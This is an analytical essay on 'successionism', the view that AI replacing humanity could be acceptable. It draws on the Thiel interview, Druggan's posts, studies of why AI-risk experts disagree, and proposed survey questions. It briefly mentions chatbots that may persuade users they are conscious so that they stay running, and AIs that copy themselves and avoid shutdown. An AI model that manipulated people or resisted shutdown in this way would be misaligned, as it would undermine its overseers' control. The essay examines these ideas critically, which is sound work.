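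### Thiel is asked whether the human race should endure

The New York Times published Ross Douthat's interview with Peter Thiel on 26 June 2025. Thiel co-founded PayPal and was an early investor in Facebook, and Douthat is a conservative columnist who often writes about religion. Much of the interview was about stagnation, Thiel's theory that scientific and economic progress slowed sharply in the 1970s. Complex reports that he told Douthat "AI's better than the alternative, and the alternative is nothing at all". He had also guessed that AI might be about as important as the internet in the late 1990s, a modest forecast by the standards of this debate.

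Douthat then changed the subject from growth to what people in AI want. He said that many of them see AI as a route to transhumanism, through either a successor species or a merger of mind and machine. According to the transcript in *The Billionaires Are Abandoning Humanity* (Heer, 2025), he asked in quick succession whether this was an irrelevant fantasy, hype, a delusion or something Thiel worried about. Thiel replied "Um, yeah", which left unclear which question he was answering.

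Douthat suggested that Thiel would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel started to speak, stopped, and said he didn't know. Douthat remarked on how long he was hesitating, and Thiel said there were "so many questions implicit in this". Douthat asked again, more simply, whether the human race should survive. Thiel said "Yes", and added, "But I also would like us to radically solve these problems."

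Thiel said the transhumanist ideal was to transform the natural human body into an immortal one. He thought surgery to change a person's sex was too small a change by comparison, since people should be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. In his view, Orthodox Christianity's complaint about transhumanism is that it doesn't go far enough either, because it leaves the soul as it was. Douthat objected that in Christianity a perfected body comes through God's grace, and that someone who tries to get one with machines is likely to end up as a character in a dystopia. Thiel replied that the biblical tradition is about overcoming nature.

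Heer, writing in The Nation, concludes that Thiel and other billionaires are "sick of the human species" and want to escape from it. He mentions Thiel's interest in freezing the dead for later revival, in floating cities and in Mars. But people who pay to have their bodies frozen want to live longer, and a Mars colony would contain humans. Though these interests may show that Thiel wants to get away from other people or their governments, they are poor evidence that he wants AIs to replace everyone, including himself.

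Techdirt's *Ideas Without Love* gives a harsher reading. It presents Thiel as a man who loves ideas more than people, and claims that he hesitated because he was weighing the intellectual merits of human extinction against some alternative. That may be true, but he could also have paused to work out whether a person with an immortal, redesigned body would still count as human.

The second explanation fits what Thiel said next much better. He wanted "us" to solve these problems, and the problem he talked about was death. In the successions that Shiller and Sutton describe, other beings inherit the world, whereas Thiel hoped that people alive now would never have to die. The theologian Albert Mohler also treats the interview as one about transhumanism. *Do the Claims of A.I. Replace Orthodox Christianity?* (Mohler, 2025) opens with the questions of whether humans can live forever and whether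 technology could let them transcend their mortality.

Thiel may also have disliked the question. Heer reports that Thiel blames the long stagnation partly on an ideology of peace and safety that took hold after the 1960s. Someone who believes this may take "you would prefer the human race to endure, right?" as the first step in an argument for slowing technology down, and might hesitate to agree before hearing the rest. This explains why Thiel complained about hidden questions, but not why he talked about transforming the body once he had said yes.

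A pause is some evidence of successionism, since most people would say yes immediately. An example with invented numbers shows how much. In a group of 100 technology investors, 5 are successionists, 25 are transhumanists who want humans to change but not to disappear, and 70 are neither. If 80% of the successionists, 50% of the transhumanists and 10% of the rest would hesitate at Douthat's question, then 23.5 people would hesitate: 4 successionists, 12.5 transhumanists and 7 others. Someone who hesitated would have a 17% chance of being a successionist, up from 5%, but would be about three times as likely to be a transhumanist as a successionist. Thiel's explanation of his own views should shift the estimate further toward transhumanism.

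Thiel didn't say what should happen to people who would refuse to have their bodies transformed or couldn't afford it. Heer's fear that the rich will leave everyone else behind applies here, even if AI replaces nobody. Douthat also never asked whether a successor species replacing humanity would be acceptable if its members led good lives. Thiel said the human race should survive, but a person could say that and regard a successor species as a way of surviving.

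### "Selfish tbh"

Michael Druggan worked at xAI until July 2025. The fullest account of what happened to him comes from Tech Issues Today, a small technology news site. That is a weak source for a story about a named person, but the account consists mostly of his own public posts, including one he later deleted, which survives in a screenshot.

Druggan had been arguing on X for what he called the "worthy successor" movement, using Faggella's term. Another user wrote, "I would prefer my child to live." Druggan replied, "Selfish tbh" (to be honest). The other user had shifted the argument from what future AIs might be worth to the life of a particular child, and Druggan's reply showed that he didn't think the child's life settled it.

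He explained his reasons in a longer post. He imagined a future AI that mattered morally 10^100 times as much as one person. Trying to stop such an AI from coming into being, he wrote, would be "extremely selfish" of him, even if it endangered him and those closest to him. He applied the same standard to his own family as to the other user's.

"Selfish" is still an odd word for what the parent said. Selfish people put themselves first, and many parents would die to save a child. The parent was partial, which means caring more about some people than others because of a relationship with them. Druggan could argue that partiality has limits. If a father could save a city only by letting his daughter die, many people would say he ought to, though few of them would call him selfish if he couldn't.

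His argument depends mostly on the size of the number. There are roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe, so an AI with 10^100 times the significance of a person would matter as much as 10^20 people for each atom. If moral significance can be added up and multiplied by probabilities, even one chance in 10^89 of creating such an AI would outweigh the lives of ten billion people. Someone who reasons this way hardly needs to forecast anything, because almost any chance is enough. Yudkowsky's 1997 argument had a similar structure, since building a superintelligence was the better choice as long as there was some chance that life had meaning.

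But a number that large can also support the opposite policy. Suppose the first superintelligence is worthless and prevents a better one from existing. By Druggan's reckoning, that loss would be 10^100 times as bad as a death. If waiting ten years raised the chance of a good outcome by even one in a billion, the wait would be worth 10^91 human lives. Waiting also has dangers, such as a war that stops anyone from building the AI, and they would matter just as much. So even someone who accepts the number needs forecasts to choose between speed and caution, and calling the parent selfish doesn't help to make them.

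It is also hard to say where such a number could come from. Druggan said moral significance depends on intelligence and emotion rather than DNA, which many critics of speciesism would find reasonable. But an AI vastly more intelligent than a person might not feel vastly more. Even if it did, someone might think all beings who can love, plan and suffer have the same right to live, however strongly they feel. Most people already think this about humans, who differ a good deal in how intensely they feel.

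Druggan announced that he had lost his job over his posts about "my stance on AI philosophy". PUPUWEB, a weaker source, reports that Musk gave "Philosophical disagreements" as the reason. That would fit with Musk's description of himself as "fully a speciesist", but it is unclear which of Druggan's claims he objected to. X users also recalled that in August 2023 Musk had offered to pay unlimited legal bills for anyone whose employer treated them unfairly for posting there.

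Druggan then said that he wasn't "anti-human" and didn't want extinction, though he still thought that creating superintelligence was "worth the risk" even if it threatened humanity. These statements are compatible with his earlier ones. They suggest that he regarded human extinction as a loss that a good enough successor would make up for. They don't show how likely he thought it was that AI would kill people, whether he meant 10^100 as an estimate or only as a way to test a principle, or whether he would have accepted a successor that killed people when it could have spared them.

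Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, recalled hearing at AI conferences that people who have children become too committed to the human species. He was speaking in the Wall Street Journal's October 2025 essay on people it called the "Cheerful Apocalyptics", excerpted by Slashdot. He said such remarks were common among AI researchers at dinners and parties. By his account, they consider favouring people over AI a "reprehensible mind virus" and think people who have caught it can't be trusted on the subject.

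Lanier was describing a view he thinks is crazy, and he named nobody, so he may have made it sound worse than its holders would. But it is similar enough to Druggan's reply to suggest that Druggan didn't invent the idea on the spot. On both accounts, love for a child distorts a person's judgement about AI. It may, but a researcher who has spent 20 years trying to build a mind is also attached to that project, and usually depends on it for a salary. A parent might also reply that people learn what a life is worth by loving a child.

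David A. Price, who wrote the essay, noticed that people with successionist views sometimes write about humanity's end in purely descriptive terms. He first came across such views in a post by Sutton, who had asked why AI shouldn't be more powerful than people if it becomes smarter, a question that a reader could take for a remark about technology. Sutton also compared AIs to children without saying what he would accept if they turned on us, and gave a plain answer only when Price asked him directly. Lanier told Price that few people hold the belief, but that those who do are "positioned in stations of great influence".

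## How often values, rather than forecasts, divide the two sides

Jaron Lanier, judging from dinners and parties, thought that few people hold successionist values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the sources of disagreement more systematically, using language models to compare thousands of pairs of opposing arguments from one podcast and sort the disagreements by type.

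The study found that people who disagree about existential risk mostly disagree about what AI will do and how it works. Values accounted for about one in nine of the basic disagreements. This is good evidence that most people who dismiss the danger aren't secretly hoping AI will replace humanity. It is weaker evidence about how many successionists there are, because the method groups people who welcome replacement with people who don't expect it.

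### Nine thousand pairs of arguments

The Lex Fridman Podcast is a series of long interviews, often with AI researchers and technology executives. Koçak and colleagues took almost every episode from April 2018 to March 2026 and had language models summarize what each guest said about AI's effects, leaving out Fridman's remarks. The models then broke each summary into conclusions and the premises behind them. DeepSeek and Claude each did every task separately, and GPT-4.1 compared their answers and made the final decision.

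A premise could be a fact about the present or past, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition, or a value judgment. The models also added premises that a guest hadn't stated but seemed to need. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the resulting chains of reasoning against the summaries and accepted 196 without reservation.

There were 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk, 106 pessimistic ones and 16 neutral ones. The models paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, which made 9,182 pairs, many of them from people who had never spoken to each other. A pair counted as a disagreement only if one person couldn't consistently hold both conclusions, and 7,526 pairs met that test.

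The models then identified the claims each pair disagreed on and classified each disagreement as a root or a derivative. A disagreement was derivative if settling another one would make it disappear, and a root otherwise. For example, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, compares it to the turbojet, which engineers made safe by refining it for decades. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks AI will probably destroy us, compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. The models classified this clash of analogies as derivative of a disagreement about forecasts, because LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and Yampolskiy doesn't.

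The models found two other root disagreements in that pair. One was whether good AIs could stop rogue ones. The other was whether people's long record of finding countermeasures to new technologies is reassuring when they might not recover from the first failure.

The table gives the results for existential risk, except in the last column, which covers every topic in the podcast. The "expected" share is how often each type would come up if disagreements were spread randomly across the guests' premises.

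| Type of premise | Example from a guest | Share of root disagreements | Expected share | Premises of this type left unstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Making AI better makes it more controllable (LeCun) | 40.1% | 28.6% | 32.3% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually (LeCun) | 25.7% | 10.7% | 4.9% |
| Factual | Nobody has kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely (Yampolskiy) | 19.0% | 38.6% | 9.1% |
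| Evaluative | Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof (Andreessen) | 11.1% | 16.6% | 42.5% |
| Definitional | Claims that nobody can test are speculation, not science (Andreessen) | 4.0% | 5.5% | 39.7% |

Guests spent a lot of time on facts, but facts were rarely the root of their disagreements. About two thirds of the root disagreements were about causal claims or forecasts. Values came up less often than chance would predict, and the gap is too large to be explained by which conclusions were sampled.

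The method can find disagreements about values when people state them. In the debate about AI and human relationships, evaluations made up about 30% of the roots. Eugenia Kuyda, the founder of an AI companion company, said that 80% of conversations with the companions made users feel better. Andrew Huberman, a neuroscientist and podcaster, preferred real human interaction but didn't dispute such figures. The models classified every disagreement between the two as evaluative.

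The result for existential risk is less clear when derivative disagreements are included, because evaluations then make up 16.0% of the total, almost exactly the expected share. Koçak and colleagues say that their conclusions hold with or without derivative disagreements, but this one does not. The difference arises because some evaluations depend on forecasts. A person who thinks a takeover is impossible may also think it would be wrong to slow research down, and would probably drop that objection if they came to believe a takeover was possible. Successionist values would remain even if both sides agreed on the forecast, so the share of evaluations among root disagreements is the better number for estimating how common those values are.

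Only part of the 11.1% can be about the successionist question of whether human extinction would be bad, and the published figures don't separate that part out. The evaluative category covers judgements about actions as well as outcomes and, as Andreessen's example shows, standards of evidence. One disagreement that the models found between Guillaume Verdon of e/acc and Nick Bostrom was about whether estimates of risk justify taking action.

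### Where a successionist ends up in the count

The models labelled each conclusion optimistic, neutral or pessimistic according to the attitude it expressed towards AI's risks and effects on society. There was no separate label for someone who expected AI to replace us and looked forward to it.

The supplement to *Why They Disagree* lists 38 kinds of argument on the optimistic side of the debate. One, made by a single guest, was that extinction caused by AI would be less bad than extinction caused by a disease. The guest thought an AI that wiped us out would probably have some higher purpose and would let the universe go on doing something interesting. A disease might kill everything on Earth, and the guest thought Earth didn't have enough time left to produce anything more meaningful. The guest didn't claim that humans would survive AI, but is still counted on the optimistic side, with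 LeCun.

Similar forecasts appear on both sides. Four guests argued that machines could carry life and the human legacy beyond Earth even if biological humans died out, and the models classified this argument as optimistic. Two argued that machines would outlast fragile humans and that the long-term future belongs to machines, which the models classified as pessimistic. The list groups arguments by the chain of causes they describe, not by how the speakers felt about the outcome, so it can't show whether any of the four would regret human extinction.

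The models may also have excluded some conflicts about values before classifying them. One person could believe both "Machines will carry our legacy into space after we are gone" and "AI will make humans obsolete", so the models might have put that pair among the 1,656 they set aside as not really disagreeing, even if one speaker was delighted by the prospect and the other appalled.

Averaging also hides small groups. If each of the 87 optimistic conclusions appeared in about the same number of pairs, each would affect only about 1.1% of the result. Suppose that three were successionist, and that every root disagreement they caused was about values. Those three would contribute 3.4 of the 11.1 percentage points, and the other 84 would average 7.9%. The published figure would be the same if none were successionist and all 87 averaged 11.1%.

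The list of arguments is probably a better guide than the average, and it suggests that few guests openly defended human extinction, which fits Lanier's impression. The list doesn't show how much those few matter, because three people in a hundred could have little influence or could be running AI companies.

### What people leave unsaid

The most obvious objection to the study is that people often don't state their values. Guests left 42.5% of their evaluative premises unstated, a higher share than for any other type of premise, but nearly always stated their forecasts. Speakers have no reason to say that extinction would be bad if they think this is obvious, and those who think it would be fine may have good reason to keep that to themselves.

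Koçak and colleagues anticipated this objection and gave two replies, the first being that the models filled in missing premises on the assumption that each speaker meant to be coherent. In the relationships debate, speakers had never stated some of the values that divided them.

This works when only one value would make an argument coherent. Suppose a guest says that machines will soon run the world and that he isn't worried. He might be assuming that the machines will treat us well, or that it doesn't matter whether they do. Either premise would make his position coherent, so the models can't use coherence to identify which one he holds. Hans Moravec's remark that he wasn't alarmed because machines would be our progeny is ambiguous in much the same way.

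Koçak and colleagues write that LeCun and Yampolskiy don't differ about values, since both treat human extinction as unacceptable. That is very likely true, but neither man's reasoning, as the models reconstructed it, contains an evaluative premise, stated or unstated. Readers reasonably assume that both men find extinction unacceptable, but they would assume the same of a successionist who argued as LeCun did.

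The second reply is that an earlier project also traced the disagreement to causal models and forecasts. It brought opposing experts together for weeks of discussion, which should have given hidden values every chance to come out.

### Eight weeks of trying to agree

The earlier project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 and published the findings in 2024 in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues.

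It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried participants were all experts, suggested by staff at the funder, Open Philanthropy, and by members of the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions, and the other two were experts. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

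At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.1%. By the end the figures were 20% and 0.12%, and many participants said they had changed their forecasts for reasons other than the arguments. Each group could summarize the other's case well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap.

The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find an AI that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues estimated that the answer to one of the top questions would narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap by only about 1.2 points. Koçak and colleagues hope that people can resolve disagreements about forecasts as evidence arrives, but this result suggests that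 doing so could take a long time.

The groups were much closer on some other forecasts. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Over the next thousand years, the worried group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing, and the sceptics gave 30%. But they differed widely on when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

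The sceptics expected machines to run the world eventually, but centuries later than the other side did. They also doubted that AIs would often develop goals that led to extinction, thought it would remain hard to kill everyone, and had more faith in society's ability to respond. The deeper differences in outlook that emerged were about whether the world usually changes slowly and how far to trust long theoretical arguments.

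This evidence partly supports Koçak and colleagues. Participants had eight weeks to say that they found extinction acceptable, and Rosenberg and colleagues do not mention anyone who did. But the institute chose people because they disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was, and mostly asked them for probabilities, so we should expect the disagreement it found to be about probabilities.

The long-range answers leave room for a disagreement about values. If a sceptic gives both median answers, and 2450 is the date by which they think displacement is as likely as not, they give displacement at least a 50% chance within a thousand years and the listed disasters a 30% chance. They must therefore give at least a 20% chance to futures in which machines are in charge and none of those disasters happens. People who agreed on all these numbers could still disagree about whether such a future would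 be good. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that their definition of an AI takeover may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad.

A successionist who expected machines to kill everyone by 2100, and thought that acceptable, would have given a high probability of catastrophe in this project and looked like a worried participant. On the podcast, the same person could have counted as an optimist. Neither study was designed to identify such people, so neither shows how many there are.

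### Kulveit's explanation and Ngo's objection

Koçak and colleagues worry that disagreements which now rest mainly on forecasts could harden into conflicts of identity and value. This could happen if people explain away each other's views, as podcast guests on both sides already do. Some optimists attribute fear of AI to robot films, something like religious belief, or the threatened status of men who are used to being the cleverest person around. Six pessimistic guests attributed the lack of fear to complacency or denial.

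Jan Kulveit's essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* gives a much more developed explanation of this kind. It starts from a theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive and tries to reduce its errors. Conflicts between a person's beliefs also count as errors, and people feel them as discomfort. When many people feel the same discomfort, an idea that relieves it can spread whether or not the idea is true.

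People who build AI while knowing the case against it feel one such conflict, but he thinks there are others. People find it sad to imagine becoming obsolete and dreadful to imagine a future without value. They also want to be on the winning side of history, and the last few centuries have taught them that technology usually makes life better. A story in which building AI is heroic and AI's triumph is both inevitable and good would relieve all of these conflicts.

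According to Kulveit, people can build that story from existing ideas, including contempt for human cruelty and stupidity, the campaign against speciesism, the image of machines as our children, and the old idea that the strong deserve to replace the weak. He adds that chatbots may now spread some of these ideas themselves, since people are more likely to keep a chatbot running if it persuades them that it is conscious and deserves care.

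This may well explain part of successionism's appeal, but it doesn't help much in telling whether a particular person is a successionist. Kulveit says that successionism is one of the less common ways to relieve the strain. A person who builds AI can also decide that the risk is low, or that it is better for responsible people to build it first. Both beliefs are forecasts, and they comfort the builder just as well. If an engineer at an AI company seems oddly calm, we can't tell from the theory which belief is the reason.

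The theory makes a testable prediction, because Kulveit expects the pressure to be strongest among people closest to AI development. But even if a survey found more successionists inside AI companies than outside, the reason might be that people who already liked the idea of machine descendants are more likely to apply for jobs there.

Kulveit also accuses successionists of a motte-and-bailey argument, in which they claim that whatever form of succession arrives by default will be good but, when challenged, retreat to the more modest claim that some succession might someday be desirable.

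This charge is useful because it shows that a successionist can't get from the modest claim to the strong one without a forecast of what AIs will be like by default. Richard Sutton came close to moving between them when he called AI's outcome an unalloyed good, though he later allowed that succession could turn out badly. Daniel Faggella doesn't make that move, since he wants people to work out which successors would be worthy before building any. Kulveit gives no example of someone who does. If one successionist makes the modest claim and another makes the strong one, they disagree with each other, and neither has switched claims.

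Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, objected in a comment on the essay that Kulveit was explaining opponents' beliefs psychologically before answering their arguments, and that belief in AI risk could be explained the same way. He agreed that people underrate how ideas spread, but thought the essay was probably a small step backwards and described it as a new weapon for the AI safety side. He compared it to a long series on cognitive bias that kept using Republicans as its example. He would have preferred one neutral essay on how ideas spread, another refuting successionism, and a third on why successionism spreads.

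Kulveit replied that he had similar concerns about the spread of belief in doom and had made notes for an essay on it. He thought readers got lost when he discussed the spread of ideas without a case study, but accepted that he could have used several. Another commenter rejected Ngo's objection altogether, arguing that people in the industry who openly want to replace humanity are dangerous and that it is worth knowing how people come to want this.

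Ngo is right about the order of Kulveit's essay. Kulveit says he will set aside whether these ideas are true, but later calls them false and dangerous and gives his reasons in an appendix. Some of those reasons are good, such as his argument that getting better at persuasion isn't the same as making progress in moral philosophy. Some ChatGPT users came to depend on it emotionally and campaigned for its rights, but hardly anyone would conclude from this that it was fit to run the world. But a reader inclined towards successionism will have spent most of the essay being told that the inclination is a symptom, and may not reach the appendix.

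The other commenter also has a point, but it applies only to people who have said that they want to replace humanity. It is harder to judge people who haven't. If you wrongly decide that an engineer wants humanity gone, you will probably stop showing him evidence about the danger, which is the one thing that might have changed his mind. The same evidence will only please an enthusiast who you wrongly assume shares your horror of extinction. Wrongly deciding that someone wants humanity gone is probably the easier mistake to make about a stranger who says AI isn't a risk, since nearly all the optimistic arguments on the podcast were about what AI will do.

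### Hanson's opposite charge

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has accused the other side of hiding its values. In essays published in 2023, he argued that much fear of AI is really fear of the future, and of descendants who will be unlike us. He wrote that even without AI, our biological descendants would eventually have far more power than we have and values we found strange, just as we would seem strange and powerful to our distant ancestors. In his view, people who accept this calmly but are horrified when the descendants are machines are favoring their own kind. He treated separately the fear that one AI will suddenly improve itself and take over the world, which he thought unlikely.

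Hanson's charge is a good challenge to anyone who objects to machine descendants only because their values will differ from ours. Such a person has to explain why machines with different values would be worse successors than people with different values. They might answer that the machines won't be conscious, which is a forecast, or object that the machines won't be human, which is the partiality Hanson has in mind.

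But many people who fear AI have given reasons other than strangeness. Two guests on the podcast argued that advanced AI or other technology could wipe out all consciousness, and that nothing in such a world would have any value. Conscious machines would remove this worry, so it isn't a prejudice against machines. The worried experts in the forecasting project expected displacement around 2045, when most of them and their children could still be alive, so they could be alarmed without holding any view about remote descendants.

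Partiality also can't easily explain why one group in that project gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and the other gave 0.12%. Disliking an outcome can make people overestimate its chances, though, and hoping for one can make them overlook its dangers. Hanson's explanation better fits someone who expects machines to take over peacefully in 2450, without harming anyone, and still objects.

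## Questions that separate the forecast from the valuation

Hanson and Kulveit both inferred other people's values from what those people feared or built. Asking people directly would be simpler, but in the best-known surveys, AI researchers estimate how likely a bad outcome is, and the wording mostly presupposes that it would be bad.

### What the surveys ask

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest survey, which people who had published at leading AI venues answered in December 2024. The results came out in September 2026. Newspapers most often quote the question about the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kestin and Soares (2026) quote that wording from the 2023 edition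 in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the 2024 question in the same terms. AI Impacts explains in its *FAQ* that it keeps almost all its questions identical between editions.

The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the middle half of the answers ranged from 1% to 25%.

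A successionist who expects machines to replace us should give a high probability of extinction, which readers will mistake for fear. Portfolio's headline says that the tech companies' rebels aren't the only ones who are afraid.

The question also combines extinction with disempowerment. Suppose a researcher gives displacement a 70% chance and thinks humans would survive it nine times out of ten. With that same forecast, she should answer 70% if she considers a comfortable loss of power as severe as extinction, and 7% if she doesn't.

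In 2023 every respondent also estimated the chance of "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)". This wording assumes that human extinction would be extremely bad, so a respondent who thinks it would be fine has to ignore either the example or the words "extremely bad".

*AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a post on LessWrong, reports that respondents gave a mean probability of 9% to an extremely bad outcome but 16.2% to extinction or severe disempowerment. The post calls this difference a contradiction, but it could in principle reveal successionist values. A reader replied that such answers are consistent if some respondents believe severe disempowerment is good, then partly retracted this because he had misread which questions the post was comparing.

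His idea fits the 9% and the 16.2%, but the seven-point gap is weak evidence about respondents' values because it has more ordinary explanations. Some respondents may think disempowerment would be bad without being extremely bad. Wording also has a large effect. When AI Impacts asked about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, the mean rose to 19.4%, even though this narrower event can't be more likely.

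Other surveys have reused the question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes putting it to language models word for word. Kestin and Soares put a version of it to the audience at a talk Soares gave at Harvard. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts about a similar outcome, which it called "mänsklighetens undergång", or the ruin of humanity. Its definition, as reported in Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, covered extinction before 2050 or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future. Any respondent who would gladly hand over control still had to count that outcome as ruin when estimating its probability.

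Kestin and Soares also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, agreement rose from 93% to 96%. Kestin and Soares compare this with agreement of 70% among American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% among Harvard undergraduates in 2024. An undergraduate who disagreed might have thought extinction unlikely, acceptable or impossible to prevent.

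*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer, because its 272 experts rated how likely each risk was separately from how severe it would be. Keeping such questions apart can change the ranking. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth of 24 risks when all the experts picked their top concerns, but twentieth by severity, which only experts in each risk rated. Still, severity measures only how bad something is, so someone who welcomed replacement could at most give it the lowest score.

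Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out why experts' estimates differ. He emailed 1,090 people and got 111 replies, about two thirds of them from academic researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" and "Existing ML paradigms can produce AGI". None of the nine is about whether replacement would be bad. For one of them, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. A successionist could agree with that simply because he doesn't regard replacement as a catastrophe.

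Fifty-seven percent of respondents agreed with the statement closest to the value question, that some AIs, now or in the future, may have a welfare of their own that we should care about. On a scale from 1 to 5, AI safety researchers averaged 4.29, academics 3.29 and people in industry 3.21. There were only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship, so the difference may not appear in a larger, more varied sample. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that people worry about AI because they think a machine's life couldn't matter.

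Field also asked when people should build AGI, with answers from "never" to "as fast as possible". Those who wanted it soon tended to agree that we can always turn AIs off, averaging 3.4, while those who answered "never" averaged 1.8. So wanting AGI soon seems to go with believing that AI will stay under control. Field found that opinions clustered around two views, that AI is a controllable tool and that it is an agent nobody can control. A successionist would fit neither cluster, since he would expect AIs to have drives of their own, doubt that anyone could switch them off, and want them as soon as possible. Counting the respondents who gave all three answers would be an easy first test for successionist views.

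A commenter on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, wrote that 5–10% of people in AI development consider it acceptable for AGI to supplant us, without giving a source. The figure may be right, but without knowing what question produced it, we can't tell whether those people would accept being replaced by a paperclip maximizer or only by a civilization of wise and happy machines.

### Six questions

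The following questions go from forecast to valuation, and then to what people should do. The wording matters more than it may appear to.

1. If AI companies carry on largely unimpeded, how likely is it that by 2100 AI systems will hold most of the power and resources that humans now hold?
2. If that happens, how likely is it that biological humans will still be alive a century later?
3. If they all die out, how good would the resulting future be, on a scale where the future you expect under human leadership is 100 and an empty universe is 0?
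4. What facts about the AIs would change that number, and to what?
5. Would your answer change if everyone had agreed to the handover, if nobody had asked them, or if the AIs had taken over by force?
6. If people could certainly prevent displacement at very little cost, should they?

**The forecast.** The clause about companies is adapted from one that Kestin and Soares added to the AI Impacts question. They admit that it may have raised their audience's estimates, but without it, forecasts about AI get mixed up with forecasts about politics. A commenter on Hanania's article pointed out that some optimists surely expect governments to ban or restrain the technology. Such a person might put the chance of displacement at 2% and still think AI is extremely dangerous. The question needs a date because, in the forecasting project that brought sceptics and worried experts together, the two groups'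 median dates for displacement were four centuries apart.

The second question is still a forecast, and it separates human extinction from disempowerment, two outcomes that AI Impacts combines. It should lead to two versions of the third question, one about a future without humans and one about a future in which they survive without power. Some people would mind the first far more than the second, while others think humans kept like pets would already have lost what mattered.

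**The valuation.** The third question fixes the outcome, so its probability no longer affects the answer. Respondents have to compare that outcome with the human future they expect, including its wars. Otherwise, enthusiasts compare real humans with ideal machines, while humanists compare ideal humans with real machines. Answers can go above 100 or below 0.

The scale doesn't work for some people. One Astral Codex Ten commenter argued that we should consider making ourselves extinct, because human life may contain more suffering than pleasure and our effect on animals is probably worse still. For him an empty universe might be better than a human one, which reverses the scale's order, and he would accept extinction without liking AI. It is therefore safer to ask people to rank three futures before using the scale: one led by humans, one led by AIs, and one with nobody in it. A successionist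 ranks the AI-led future at or near the top, while someone who merely despairs of humanity may rank the empty universe there.

**Consent.** The fifth question covers three routes to the same outcome. A person might give the AI future 120 and still say that nobody may kill people to bring it about. Someone who gives the same answer for all three routes cares only about the outcome.

Asking about force is complicated because people also have views about fighting back. Another commenter, a utilitarian, distrusted Alexander's intuition that we should fight off the cultured aliens. He thought that resisting invaders usually makes sense because it deters the next invasion, whereas replacement by AI would happen only once. He thought a million people facing extermination shouldn't use a weapon that would kill ten million and had a 10% chance of saving them, even if they had no other way to survive.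 Someone else replied that people have a right to defend themselves whatever the total suffering. Neither view requires thinking the invaders were in the right, so "may the AIs do this?" and "how much harm may people do to stop them?" should be separate questions.

**Endorsement or resignation.** Resignation can look like approval, so the sixth question asks whether to prevent displacement, assuming prevention would work. Someone who is only resigned then has no reason to give up and will say yes, while someone who wants displacement will say no.

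The interviewer needs to specify what "at very little cost" means. To avoid political objections like Sutton's, the interviewer can stipulate that the AI companies stop voluntarily and that the only downside is a one-month delay to some medical research. The interviewer can then lengthen the delay to a year or twenty years. The point at which people change their minds shows roughly how much they care.

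A "no" can still mean more than one thing. Someone might think the AI future is worse than ours and still answer "no" because they believe we have no right to keep conscious beings from governing themselves. That is a view about rights, and a follow-up question about AIs that feel nothing should reveal it.

### What the successor would have to be like

In the fourth question, an interviewer can describe an attractive successor and then remove one property at a time. Alexander's list in *Should The Future Be Human?* is a good place to start because he explains why a successor might lack each one.

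Alexander thinks erasing consciousness from the universe might be a total loss. If we are lucky, anything clever enough to outcompete us will be at least as conscious as we are, but consciousness might also arise in only a tiny fraction of the useful ways to process information. AIs seem more likely to have individuality, because millions of copies of models like GPT are already running, but copies working together could be more like a hive mind than a nation. Even a paperclip maximizer would study physics to make better paperclips, so when asking about curiosity, the interviewer should ask about AIs that wonder about things of no use to them. Alexander suspects that music is a by-product of how human brains happen to work, in which case machines might have none.

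Suppose a woman rates a successor with all these properties at 110, one lacking only individuality at 100, one lacking only art at 85 and one lacking only consciousness at 0. Art may not be worth 25 points to her in every successor, since she might see no value in paintings that nobody experiences. The interviewer therefore has to ask about combinations of properties, but should stop before she loses interest.

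Alexander's readers disagreed about the list. One thought art and individuality didn't matter if the new beings felt more joy than suffering. He compared thinking less of them for the source of their joy to looking down on people who enjoy genre novels. Others replied that this would commit him to accepting wireheading, which means stimulating a mind's pleasure directly while it does nothing else. He didn't see what was wrong with that, provided the joy was real. Another reader compared joy to a finger pointing at creativity, learning and friendship, and thought a universe full of joy alone would lack the things joy points to.

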